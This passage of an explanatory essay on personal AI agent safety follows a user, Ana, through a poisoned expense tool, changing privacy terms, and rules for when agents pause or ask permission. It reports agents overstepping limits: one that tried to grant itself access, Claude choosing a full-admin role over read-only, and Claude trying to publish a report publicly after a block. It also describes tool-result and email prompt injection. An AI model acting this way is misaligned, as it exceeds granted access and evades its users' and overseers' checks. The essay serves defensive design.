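The agent's provider then reviews what the tool has returned since October 2. One answer included a claim that Ana's web designer had a new bank account, and the agent had saved this in its memory. The agent was going to pay the designer's €180 invoice on Monday without asking Ana, because the amount is under her €200 limit. The software now holds the payment, and Ana calls the designer on a number from last year's contract and learns that he hasn't changed banks.

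This makes an attack much more likely. The provider cancels the token for Ana's expense account. Her mail and bank tokens can stay, since the log shows that neither ever went to the tool. But one of the receipts contained a link that opens her hotel chain account without a password. Ana goes to the hotel chain's website herself, ends all open sessions and sets a new password. She also changes her expense account password everywhere else she has used it, but waits to change it at the expense company until the company has secured its site.

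According to the log, the agent sent 23 receipts on October 2 and 9. They include Ana's bank account number and the names and addresses of four clients. She can't do much about the account number except watch for strange debits. The client data may create a legal duty, because she handles it for her business. Under the GDPR, she generally has to report a breach to her data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

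The provider sends its report to the registry and phones the expense company on a number from an old invoice. The company discovers that an intruder redirected its address on October 1. Its software was sound, so Ana can use the tool again once the company has regained control of the address and explained what it repaired. She approves the connection as if it were new, and the provider obtains a new token. The agent then refiles the receipts from October 2 onward, using the originals in her mailbox.

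If the company itself had moved hosts and widened the request, and its data had been in order, Ana would only have had to decide whether to share whole emails. A lawful change in how the company uses receipts it already receives raises other questions, since the tool may work as before.

### Ordinary updates that look like attacks

Software changes all the time, so an agent that stops at every change could become useless. In Kraishan's census, 40.6 percent of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version by August 2026 had changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. Of the 8,900, 370 (4.2 percent) had moved to a different host. Kraishan believes most of those moves were routine, but the registry doesn't show whether a server migrated or was taken over, and it doesn't record versions of tool definitions.

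Even a good detector would mostly raise false alarms when malicious changes are rare. Suppose one change in a thousand is malicious, and a detector catches 95 percent of the malicious changes but also flags 5 percent of the harmless ones. Then only about one alarm in 54 is real. If Ana is asked about the other 53 too, she will soon approve changes without reading them.

A provider can spare Ana most of these questions by reviewing each new tool description once for all its users. Until the review is done, the model can keep using the description she approved, as long as the tool still accepts the same inputs. Changes in wording alone would then rarely interrupt her. Calls to the tool should stop immediately if it has a new host, sends data to a new recipient or requests more data, because the old description is no longer accurate about where her data goes. Kraishan similarly recommends treating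 a change of host as a new release that needs the user's consent.

That arrangement works only if somebody does the reviewing. OpenClaw's users would have to rely on the registry or a scanner, or accept more interruptions.

### False reports

If a system cuts off tools quickly, a company could exploit it by falsely reporting a rival's expense tool as malicious just before the tax deadline. Sharing warnings between agents increases the damage. *MCPShield*'s design can turn its findings into signatures for other agents to use, so one mistaken or dishonest finding could disconnect the same tool from thousands of users.

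A needless pause means Ana has to upload a few receipts, but a needless block in the registry could lose the company most of its customers. So it makes sense to require little evidence for a pause on one user's account and much more for a registry block. A single outside report should lead to a review, and at most a short pause that ends automatically unless someone confirms the problem. Permanent removal should require evidence that another person can check, such as a copy of the bad version or a log showing an email sent to the wrong address. The tool's maker should be able to see the evidence and respond to it.

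Registries shouldn't accept a scanner's finding as proof. When Kraishan checked 294 of his own scanner's findings by hand, only 165 were correct. Reports also need to identify the exact package and publisher. Paubox reported that after the postmark-mcp theft, the real Postmark had to state publicly that the package was not its own. A block on everything with "postmark" in its name would also have blocked the company whose code the thief had copied.

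## Services that change how they use data

In October an intruder caused the trouble with Ana's expense tool. The company behind the tool could also openly, and perhaps lawfully, change how it uses her receipts. Her permission would still be valid and the tool would still produce her reports, so neither a token check nor a fingerprint of the tool would reveal the change.

### Consent to a particular use

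When Ana connected the tool, she agreed to let one company use her receipts to prepare her expense reports. If the company starts training AI models on them, that use falls outside her consent, even though she has withdrawn nothing. The grant can't reflect this because it specifies only what the company can access.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum stated this idea most precisely in her 2004 theory of contextual integrity. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) summarizes the theory as saying that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, rather than simply on secrecy or personal control. A patient who tells her doctor about an illness expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but not her employer.

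*Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists five features of any such flow: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which it is sent. All five have to fit the norms. On a normal Friday, Ana's agent sends the expense company receipts about Ana and her clients, on the condition that the company uses them for her reports. If the company trains a model on the receipts, the first four features stay the same, but the company violates the transmission principle.

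The GDPR has a similar principle, purpose limitation, which restricts uses that are incompatible with the purpose for which a company collected the data. *Beyond Disclosure* points out that a legal purpose doesn't match the theory exactly, because the theory also covers who the parties are. A data broker could buy the expense company and keep preparing reports. The purpose would be the same, but a company Ana never chose would have her receipts.

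The theory is harder to apply to AI agents. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a dispute over whether to revise, supplement or replace it, because an agent works in many settings at once and some of them have no settled norms yet. Few people, for example, have firm expectations about what a model may learn from a hotel bill. An agent can avoid much of this difficulty by comparing a new use with the terms that applied when Ana gave her permission, rather than with what people generally expect. This requires the agent provider's software to save those terms with the grant.

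### What a change can alter

A change of terms can involve a new purpose for the data, new recipients, a different retention period or a new owner of the company, or it can involve only new wording.

In 2025, LinkedIn told members in the EU, the UK and several other places that from November 3 it would start using their profile details and public posts, but not their private messages, to train models that generate content. LinkedIn included members by default, but they could turn the setting off.

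Google changed what controls whether its advertising business, Google Ads, receives data from Google Analytics, which many websites use to measure their visits. An Analytics setting called Google Signals used to help control whether Analytics also collected cookies and identifiers for Google Ads. Since June 15, 2026, the only control has been Consent Mode, which passes on each visitor's own choice about advertising. Google announced the change in a notice to website owners, so an ordinary visitor had no reason to see it.

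When the genetic testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, it told customers that any buyer would have to follow the law on their data. In July it announced its sale to a nonprofit founded by its co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, which had promised to keep the existing privacy policy. The customers' terms stayed the same, but a different organization now held their genetic data.

Anthropic's 2025 change to its retention period is also a case where the company changing its terms supplies the agent. In August, Anthropic asked users of its consumer plans, including those who used its coding agent Claude Code, whether it could train models on their chats and coding sessions. If they agreed, it would keep their new or resumed sessions for five years instead of 30 days. Users eventually had to choose before they could continue, so Anthropic did not treat silence as agreement. But the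 switch in the prompt was on by default, so a user who quickly clicked "Accept" agreed to both the training and the longer retention.

An agent is badly placed to advise its user on a change in how its provider uses data, because the company that wants the data also controls the model giving the advice. The provider should ask the user directly whether to accept the change, with neither answer preselected, and the agent should not recommend one. Providers' current promises should also be recorded. Meta currently promises not to share Muse conversations with its advertising systems, but in December 2025 it began using conversations with its older assistant, Meta AI, to choose people's content and ads in most countries.

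Other changes have no effect on anyone's data. ConductAtlas (2026), an automated policy tracker, recorded an edit to Fireworks AI's privacy policy on July 6, 2026, that removed an announcement about a new model from the document's title. The agent doesn't need to tell Ana about an edit like this.

### The law on new purposes

Article 6(4) of the GDPR applies when a company wants to use personal data for a purpose other than the one it collected the data for. Unless the person consents to the new purpose or a law provides for it, the company has to assess whether the two purposes are compatible. The article names five factors, which would apply to Ana's receipts as follows:

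- The link between the purposes. It is closer if the model only learns to read receipts than if it learns to write advertisements.
- The context, especially the relationship between the person and the company. Ana is a paying customer who expects confidentiality.
- The nature of the data. A pharmacy receipt can reveal an illness.
- The possible consequences for people. A model might later repeat a client's name.
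- Safeguards, such as encryption or the removal of names.

The article doesn't say how to weigh these factors, and the company makes the first assessment itself. If it originally relied on Ana's consent, it will generally need new consent for training, because consent under the GDPR covers only specific purposes. It might try to rely on another legal ground instead. In May 2025, a regional appeals court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public posts, accepting that Meta had a legitimate interest in doing so and that users could object. That ruling is less useful to the expense company because Ana's receipts were never public.

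Under Article 13(3), the company must tell Ana about the new purpose before using her data for it, along with relevant details such as how long it will keep the data and what rights she has. The article sets no minimum notice period and does not require the company to ask her permission. A company with a good argument that the new purpose is compatible with the original one can therefore begin the new use lawfully without her agreement. An agent that treats her silence as a refusal protects her more strictly than the law requires.

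The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Its blog post *AI (and other) Companies* (2024) discusses companies that quietly rewrite their terms to get training data. According to Mondaq, the post warns that a company may break the law if it starts sharing data or using it for AI training and tells people only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms. A company also cannot decide on its own to abandon the privacy promises it made when it collected the data.

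The post is non-binding guidance from an FTC whose leadership has since changed, but it builds on earlier cases. Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024) cites the FTC's charge that Gateway Learning, the company behind Hooked on Phonics, changed its policy without notice or consent so that it could share customers' data. The 2004 settlement barred the company from applying such changes to data it already held unless customers agreed. In 2023 the FTC brought a similar case against Vitagene, a DNA testing company that had widened the list of businesses it could share existing customers' data with.

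More recent penalties in California were for failing to honor opt-outs rather than for changing terms. PPC Land reports that Disney settled for $2.75 million in February 2026 over opt-outs that didn't work properly on Disney+ and Hulu, and that PlayOn Sports was fined $1.1 million in March for similar violations.

### Privacy terms that software can read

An agent could check terms far more reliably if companies published them in a standard machine-readable format. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, tried this in 2002 with the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P). A website published a file that stated, in fixed categories, what data it collected, why, who received it and how long the site kept it. The user's browser compared the file with her preferences and could warn her or block a cookie.

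P3P failed because few browsers supported it fully and websites gained little from describing themselves accurately. Internet Explorer 6 blocked some cookies from sites without an acceptable short coded policy, so many sites published one that satisfied the browser, whether or not it was true. In 2010, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found errors in about a third of some 33,000 short policies. Google's policy was a sentence saying that it was not a P3P policy, which Internet Explorer accepted because it ignored codes it didn't recognize. The consortium formally retired the standard in 2018.

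In January 2026, the IEEE, an engineering association, published a newer standard, IEEE 7012, known as MyTerms. Under it, the user, or software acting for her, offers the company an agreement from a list kept by a neutral organization, much as a photographer chooses a Creative Commons license. The company can accept or decline, and the standard doesn't cover negotiating the wording. If the company accepts, both sides sign and keep matching records.

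This would give Ana's agent a small number of fixed texts to understand instead of a different one for every company. The agent would also hold its own copy of what the expense company had agreed to, which the company could not replace by editing a page on its website. But use of the standard is voluntary, and a company that earns money from data has little reason to sign an agreement forbidding that. The software is also at an early stage. *MyTerms Contract Negotiation Protocol (MCNP)* (Curtis, 2026), which proposes a way to host, sign and audit the agreements, is an individual draft due to expire on November 21, 2026.

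### Comparing versions of a policy

For now, an agent usually has to read the same privacy policies as everyone else, and these change often. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covers 22 versions of OpenAI's policy from February 2021 to June 2025 and 13 of Anthropic's from February 2023 to May 2025. That is a new version from each company roughly every two and a half months. If Ana's agent were connected to twenty companies that changed their policies as often, Ana would face about eight new versions a month.

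Tao and colleagues recovered the old versions from a public web archive. An agent provider should instead save a copy when the user connects a service, because the archive may not have one from that day.

The first step in comparing two versions needs no AI model. Tao and colleagues' software splits both versions into sentences and drops those that are identical. It then pairs each remaining old sentence with the most similar new one. It marks the old sentence as modified if the similarity score is above 0.5 and as deleted if not. It counts unmatched new sentences as additions. Across all the companies studied, this produced 3,463 edits, which two people then sorted by subject.

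Software of this kind finds edits but doesn't separate important ones from trivial ones, since "We do not sell your receipts" and "We sell your receipts" are nearly identical as text. It is also less reliable when a company reorganizes a whole document. *ConsentDiff at Scale* (Guo, 2025) tracked 2,400 websites for nine months, matching clauses by meaning as well as wording, and found that mistakes were concentrated in large template rewrites. According to an automated summary by ConductAtlas, OpenAI reorganized its policy in this way in March 2026, removing the separate sections on retention, disclosure and data controls and merging or moving their content. A program that compares clause by clause could report a moved promise as deleted, or miss a real deletion.

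A language model can read for meaning, but it also makes mistakes. Aryal, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in *A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs*. For passages about sharing data with other companies, 91.4 percent of the models' labels agreed with those of human experts, but the models found only 70.8 percent of the passages the experts had labeled. They did much worse at finding contradictions within a policy, where only 18 of the 120 they reported were real. The models still beat the older specialized tools, which found no real contradictions.

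If a model misses 29.2 percent of the passages about sharing, a second, independent reading would reduce the misses to about 8.5 percent (0.292²). The true gain is probably smaller, because two models are likely to miss the same badly written sentences. Variety helped somewhat in the search for contradictions, where 15 of the 18 real ones were each found by only one combination of model and prompt.

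Neither of these tasks involved comparing two versions. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) came closer in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, where they asked models to check answers that cited an internet technical standard that a newer one had replaced. The models saw the opening summaries of both documents, and sometimes a line from a record of replacements. In 24 cases the record omitted the replacement, so its line wrongly listed the old standard as still in force.

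| Model | Replacements caught from the two texts alone (of 24) | Caught when the record wrongly showed the old standard as in force (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

Privacy policies are a different kind of text, so the exact figures may not apply to them. But an agent provider could easily cause the same problem by giving the model a note such as "no change since February" when the provider's own software had missed an update. When warned that the record might be incomplete, three of the models again caught most of what they had been missing, though false alarms also returned.

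The provider should therefore use ordinary software to fetch the policy and detect whether any word has changed, which it can do without error. A model should then get the full old and new texts, with no note on whether the terms are current, and explain the difference. If the model finds no important change and the data is sensitive, a person at the provider should also check the explanation. As with new tool descriptions, one check can serve every user.

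### What a policy cannot show

Even a perfect comparison covers only what a company says it does, so it can miss changes in conduct, as the Google Signals change shows. Some website owners had kept Signals off as a backup in case their cookie banners failed to pass on a visitor's refusal. After June 15, 2026, turning Signals off no longer kept identifiers from Google Ads, so a site with a faulty banner could begin sending them there with no change to its privacy policy.

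How much difference this made is uncertain. ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* reported that the share of American sites ignoring visitors' opt-out signals rose from 81 to 87 percent, and the share of European sites tracking people who had rejected cookies rose from 52 to 56 percent. The figures appear to come from Privado AI, which sells software for finding such failures.

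Privado's own publications don't quite match those figures. *48% of most visited websites misconfigure Google Consent Mode* (Werner, 2026) gives 87 percent as the share of sites that failed at least one check under California's privacy law, which is broader than ignoring an opt-out. Privado AI's *The State of Google Consent Mode* puts tracking after a refusal at 44 percent of sites in France and 47 percent in the UK. The company scanned the sites on June 11 and again on June 16, according to its press release, and two scans can't separate the effect of Google's change from other changes websites made that week. ITPro also wrote that Signals was gone, but Google's notice describes a setting that still exists with a narrower role.

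Tracking after a refusal was already common before the change. In April, The Markup (2026) reported on an audit of more than 7,000 popular websites, visited from a California address with an opt-out signal on. Google continued to track in 86 percent of cases. Google replied that the audit rested on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of its products, according to Search Engine World's *Opt-Out, Still Tracked*.

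Outsiders can run such audits because cookies and web requests are visible in the visitor's browser. *AudAgent* (2025) applies the same idea to AI agents, using software that checks how an agent handles data against a privacy policy while the agent is running. None of these methods can show what happens on the expense company's own servers. For that, Ana's agent has to rely on the company's statements, on regulators and on former employees who speak out.

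### Ana's receipts as training data

On Tuesday, November 10, the expense company emails its customers to say that from December 1 it will also use their receipts to train its AI models, and that anyone who keeps using the service accepts the new terms. The agent provider's software compares the notice with the terms it saved in October, when Ana reconnected the tool after the attack.

| | Terms saved in October | Terms from December 1 |
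|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Preparing Ana's expense reports | The same, plus training the company's models |
| Recipients | The company and its hosting provider | The same |
| Retention | Until Ana deletes a receipt | The same for receipts, with no end date for what a model has learned |
| Owner | The company's founders | The same |

The software then checks whether the change applies to receipts the company already has. It does, so a receipt sent this Friday would become training data in December. The agent therefore pauses new transfers immediately. If the new terms had covered only receipts sent from December 1, Friday collections could have continued until November 27.

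Ana gets a short message: "From December 1, your expense company will also use your receipts to train its AI." In the same message, she learns that new receipts are on hold and can choose to allow the new use, stop using the company or look for another tool. She can open both versions of the terms with one click, but she doesn't need to read them to answer.

Her agent may be able to spare her the decision. If the company offers a setting that excludes her receipts from training, the agent can turn it on, confirm that it was saved, tell her, and resume the collection. This only limits her data to the uses she already allowed, and she can quickly reverse it.

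If there is no such setting and Ana doesn't answer, the hold continues. The GDPR's preamble also rules out silence and preticked boxes as consent. The company's notice, however, treats continued use as acceptance, so if the agent kept sending receipts every Friday, the company would count Ana as having accepted the change when she hadn't decided anything. Ana can go back to uploading receipts by hand, although that might also count as acceptance. The agent should remind her before her next report is due.

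If she refuses, the agent ends the connection and asks the company to erase the receipts it has, preferably before the training starts on December 1.

Even if Ana agrees, her clients' names and addresses remain a problem. She is probably the controller of that data and the expense company her processor, which may use it only on her instructions. A processor that chooses its own purpose becomes a controller for that purpose, and Ana would need a legal basis for passing on her clients' details for it. She can therefore agree to the use of her own train tickets much more easily than to the use of a client's invoice, and the agent should point this out when it asks for her agreement.

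A hold would achieve much less if Ana's mail host announced that it would use the text of messages for advertising. The host already has her messages and receives new ones whether or not the agent reads them, so stopping the agent's work with her mail would deprive Ana of its help without affecting the host. The agent should instead tell her about the change, turn off the advertising use if the host allows it, and offer to help her move to another host.

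### Whether an agent may accept new terms

The case for letting the agent accept is that Ana would probably click "accept" without reading anything. IEEE's *Individual Defined Privacy Terms Roadmap* describes privacy policies as so long that people rarely read them, and Tao and colleagues found that AI providers' policies demand college-level reading ability. An agent that had compared both versions would be acting on more information than Ana would, and would spare her dozens of prompts a year.

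Contract law would not necessarily prevent this. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions. The IEEE standard likewise allows the parties "or their agents" to sign, and expressly includes software acting as an agent for either side.

But a binding contract isn't the same as consent to the use of personal data. The GDPR defines consent as a specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the person's own wishes. Ana's instruction to "handle my expenses" doesn't indicate whether she wants her receipts in a training set, and if she hasn't decided, her agent can't indicate her wishes by clicking "agree".

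The agent can also be wrong in ways that favor the company. *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (2025) found problems in 60 of 368 answers that a language model gave about privacy policies. In 12 of them, the model repeated the policy's flattering, marketing-like language, and in another 12 it left out relevant information. A company that knew agents were reading its terms could word those terms to get a favorable summary. Accepting the terms will also often be the quickest way for an agent to finish a task such as booking a train.

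As with doubtful stop orders, one mistake can do more harm than the other. Wrongly accepting a new use of data may put Ana's clients' details into a model permanently, whereas wrongly refusing one leaves some receipts waiting until she notices. So the agent should be able to refuse a new use on its own, but should accept one only within limits that Ana has set in advance. For example, she might let a company keep ordinary receipts for up to two years but make every decision about training, advertising or health data herself.

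California law already lets users opt out through software. A browser can send each website a signal called Global Privacy Control, and businesses covered by the state's privacy law must treat it as a valid opt-out request. *Background and Development of Global Privacy Control* (Zimmeck, 2026) compares the signal to a little robot pressing the opt-out button. The user makes one general choice, and the software repeats it on every website she visits.

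Acceptance could work similarly under the IEEE standard, because Ana would choose an agreement once and her agent would sign only that one. With a company's own terms, the agent can accept changes that affect only the wording or that narrow the use of her data, such as a shorter retention period, but it should first check the rest of the document. New terms often arrive as one package, and comparing only the data terms won't reveal a higher price or a clause that sends disputes to private arbitration. If the package contains anything like that, Ana should decide, even if the privacy changes are harmless.

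## When the agent should ask and when it should act first

An agent may reduce its own access without asking, but it must always ask before widening or restoring it. For example, Ana's agent can refuse a new use of her receipts on its own, but it can accept one only within limits she has set. The same rule applies to doubtful stop orders and suspect tools.

The main reason is that wrongly taking access can do more harm than wrongly giving it up. If the agent gives up access it should have kept, Ana usually has to do a job by hand. If it takes access it shouldn't have, it can lose her money or expose her data, and she may be unable to undo either.

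The rule also limits what an attacker can gain. The agent reads strangers' emails and web pages, and some may contain instructions meant for it. If the agent can reduce its access but not restore it, these instructions can at worst make it stop working. Otherwise, an attacker could persuade it to lift any limit Ana sets.

Agents sometimes try to get more access even when nobody is attacking them. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product developer Vivek Vuppala describes testing an office assistant that could file requests for access. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a similar case inside the company. Claude was supposed to set up read-only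 access to billing data but chose a role with full administrative control, and an automatic check stopped it.

Restoring access counts as widening it, even if the agent paused the access itself, because whatever persuaded the agent to pause access could also persuade it to restore access. A reviewer at the agent provider can lift a pause after finding that the alarm was false. A pause can also end on a set date or after a check by the provider's software, if the provider set that condition when the pause began. In either case, the agent's model does not make the decision. When the agent asks Ana to restore access, it should ask for no more than it had before, so that it can't use a pause to bargain for wider access.

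The agent may reduce only its own access without asking. Canceling Ana's standing order at the bank or closing an account would change her affairs, so the agent has to ask first.

### When to pause

When the agent has a suspicion of its own, a simple test is to pause if

*p* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the probability that carrying on will cause harm, *L* is the loss if it does, and *c* is the cost of pausing. When Ana herself orders a stop, the agent obeys without doing this calculation.

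Take the invented detector for hostile tool changes again, but suppose that it flags only 2 percent of the harmless changes instead of 5. It still catches 95 percent of the hostile ones, and one change in 1,000 is still hostile. Out of 100,000 changes, it would raise these alarms:

| | Changes | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 99,900 | 1,998 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,093 |

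An alarm is right in 95 of 2,093 cases, or about 4.5 percent. If a hostile tool would cost Ana €5,000 and a pause costs her €20 in time and trouble, the expected loss from carrying on is about €227, so the agent should pause even though the alarm is probably false. With these costs, it should pause whenever the chance of harm is above 0.4 percent.

Permanent removal needs stronger evidence than a pause. Removing every tool that sets off an alarm would cut off about 21 honest tools for each hostile one. If it costs Ana €300 to find and set up a replacement, removing a tool on the alarm alone costs her about €286 on average in needless replacements, more than the €227 at stake. The pause already protects her, so there is time for a second check. Suppose that check flags 90 percent of hostile tools and 1 percent of honest ones, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. If it also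 flags the tool, the chance that the tool is hostile rises from 4.5 to about 81 percent.

### Losing the bank on the day the rent is due

The rule faces its hardest test when an agent does harm by reducing its own permissions. Ana has given her agent a separate permission to pay her rent of €900. On the morning the rent is due, the agent finds that an email it read overnight contained hidden instructions about payments. It can't tell whether the instructions changed its list of payees, so it suspends its own access to the bank and messages Ana. She is on a long flight and doesn't see the message, so the rent goes unpaid and the landlord charges her a €50 late fee.

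Ana would have been better off if the agent had done nothing, but the agent didn't know that. Suppose there was a 5 percent chance of tampering, which could have sent €2,000 in rent and bills to a thief. The expected loss was then €100, twice the late fee. If the agent had needed Ana's permission to stop payments, they would have stayed open during the flight, and a thief could have used them.

The calculation changes if a late payment would let the landlord end her lease, a loss she would put at €6,000. Even with only a one-in-ten chance that she misses the message, stopping the rent now costs €600 on average. The agent should then make a smaller cut, such as holding every payment except the rent, and the provider's software can check the landlord's account number against the bank's own record of last month's payment. The rule allows the agent to cut off everything, but the agent should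 usually choose the smallest cut that removes the danger.

As with a doubtful stop order, the agent should suspend the access rather than disconnect the account, so that Ana can restore it in one step when she lands. But if someone may have stolen a credential, the provider should cancel it at once.

### How carefully people approve

Every request to restore or widen a permission goes to Ana or a reviewer, so the rule protects her only if one of them reads it. People often ignore or misunderstand such requests. Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions once, before installation, and users had to accept them all or do without the app. In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley found that 17 percent of users looked at the list and 3 percent could correctly answer three questions about it. Android later switched to asking when an app first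 needs a permission, which gives users more context but also more prompts.

Agents bring back the problem on a larger scale, because one task can require dozens of decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it approval fatigue when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By Anthropic's count, users of its coding agent Claude Code approve 97 percent of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the commands are probably safe. So the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

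An automated classifier blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands. Anthropic used the results to justify making the classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. Willison finds the case against constant approval convincing but points out that 11 percent of the commands still got through.

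The agent should pause a suspect tool before asking Ana about it. In the example above, letting the tool continue costs €227 on average. If Ana were as inattentive as those testers and caught only 13.6 percent of hostile tools in time, asking her while the tool kept running would save about €31 of that.

Programmers describe their own habits more favorably. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed software practitioners who use agents, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 20.6 percent said they approved by default, and 33.6 percent said they had become less careful over time. About three quarters said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely.

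### Fewer prompts do not guarantee better answers

One remedy is to ask less often. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 participants from outside the software industry, who were much more like Ana. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were part of the agent's assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages or posting publicly that the user was traveling.

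People in the first group approved or refused every action themselves. In the second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the people, including all seven that nobody had requested. People in the third group first wrote four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting, and reading private information.

| Who decides | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions approved when the participant was asked | Unrequested actions that went ahead in total |
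|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18.0 | 40% | 40% |
| A model first, then the user | 10.0 | 46% | 46% |
| The user's own rules, then the user | 10.9 | 67% | 60% |

The people who wrote rules saw fewer prompts than the first group and approved more of what they should have questioned. They had chosen "ask" for 81 percent of their rules, which left those decisions for later. Part of the gap in approvals comes from selection, because people who chose "never" for a category got no prompts about it, leaving more permissive people to answer them. But selection can't explain the difference in the last column, which counts everyone. Perhaps people relaxed once they had set up rules, though Yan did not test this. Participants felt about equally in control in all three groups.

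The simulation put no real money at risk, and Yan recruited part of the third group later without random assignment, so the exact differences are uncertain. Still, a provider can't assume that Ana will read ten prompts more carefully than eighteen. The prompts in the study described each action but left participants to notice that nobody had asked for it. A request should tell the user when an action is one that nobody asked for.

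Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents and 3 percent of individual permission requests. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more closely, but it could also mean that plans give them more to disagree with. Either way, when the agent asks them to approve a plan, people are using the opportunity to change what it does.

Experienced programmers partly replace approving an agent's actions with watching it work and interrupting when needed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5 percent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) to about 9 percent. Ana can't copy this approach because she is often away while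 her agent works, and nobody else is watching it.

The same research found that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. It stops to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

### Which decisions should reach the user

Commercial agents often make users choose between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer that they can neither inspect nor control, according to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), which reviewed 21 proposed systems and five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. When Meta launched Muse, its executives acknowledged the danger of users approving requests reflexively, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta lets users choose how often Muse checks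 in with them.

"Always allow" also reduces prompts, but it widens what the agent may do, as Matt Robb found. It is safer to limit where the agent can act and let it act without asking inside those limits. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer, reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84 percent. Ana's mailbox and bank account have no sandbox, but limiting the agent to reading and drafting comes fairly close, because neither changes anything outside the mailbox or account.

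*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a way to sort the rest. Software first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a low-risk list, and sends everything else to a person. The lists are based on whether an action can be undone and how much damage it would do if it were wrong. For Ana, sending a password to a stranger would be forbidden, and checking a train time would be low-risk. The decision to pay a €600 hotel deposit would go to her.

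An agent should not try to get around a block. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that its classifier would become the default in most Claude apps, blocking risky actions "while Claude looks for another route". That is harmless if the other route is safer, such as saving a draft instead of sending it. But in one of Anthropic's examples, an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude's next idea was to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, which the classifier also caught. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and this is a sensible limit for personal agents too.

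### Predicting the user's answer

An agent could ask even less often if it could predict Ana's answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed about 200 people scenarios in which an assistant was about to share their data with a tool. They then built a model that predicted each person's choices from that person's earlier answers and those of similar people.

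The model Wu and colleagues tested predicted people's decisions correctly 85.1 percent of the time. It approved 15.2 percent of the requests that the person had refused, and refused 14.8 percent of those the person had approved. Accuracy rose to 94.4 percent for its most confident predictions, but these covered only about a quarter of the requests, so the user would still have to answer the rest. The test was also easier than real life because it counted only the cases in which people had chosen "always share" or "never share", and left out those in which they wanted to be asked again next time.

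*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025) had language models decide whether phone apps should get access to things like the camera or contacts. The models matched the majority's choice in up to 86 percent of tasks, but agreement with some individuals was as low as 27 percent. Giving the models a short statement of a person's privacy preferences improved the results for many people and worsened them for others.

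It isn't clear that a model should aim to match what people choose. In a study by Groschupp and colleagues, people who were shown the decisions on which the model had disagreed with them preferred the model's choice 49 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues found that people who wrongly believed a tool needed some piece of data shared it about 78 percent of the time. A model trained on such answers learns to repeat the mistakes. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

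A more basic objection is that a predicted yes is not consent. Ana's friend may be quite sure that Ana would lend her the car, but she doesn't have permission to take it until Ana agrees. Consent is something Ana does, and she can withhold it for reasons that don't appear in her past behavior, such as a phone call yesterday.

Human assistants often act on predictions. Nobody objects when Tomás picks the envelopes Ana would have picked, because he is doing a job she gave him. Similarly, the agent can use predictions to decide how to use a permission it holds, but it needs Ana to decide what the permission covers.

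The agent can safely act on a prediction that Ana will refuse. It can drop the request or hold the action, and a wrong guess causes her some inconvenience. If the model predicts that she will agree, the agent should still ask when the action needs new access. Predictions can also help the agent choose which questions to ask first when several are waiting.

### What a useful request contains

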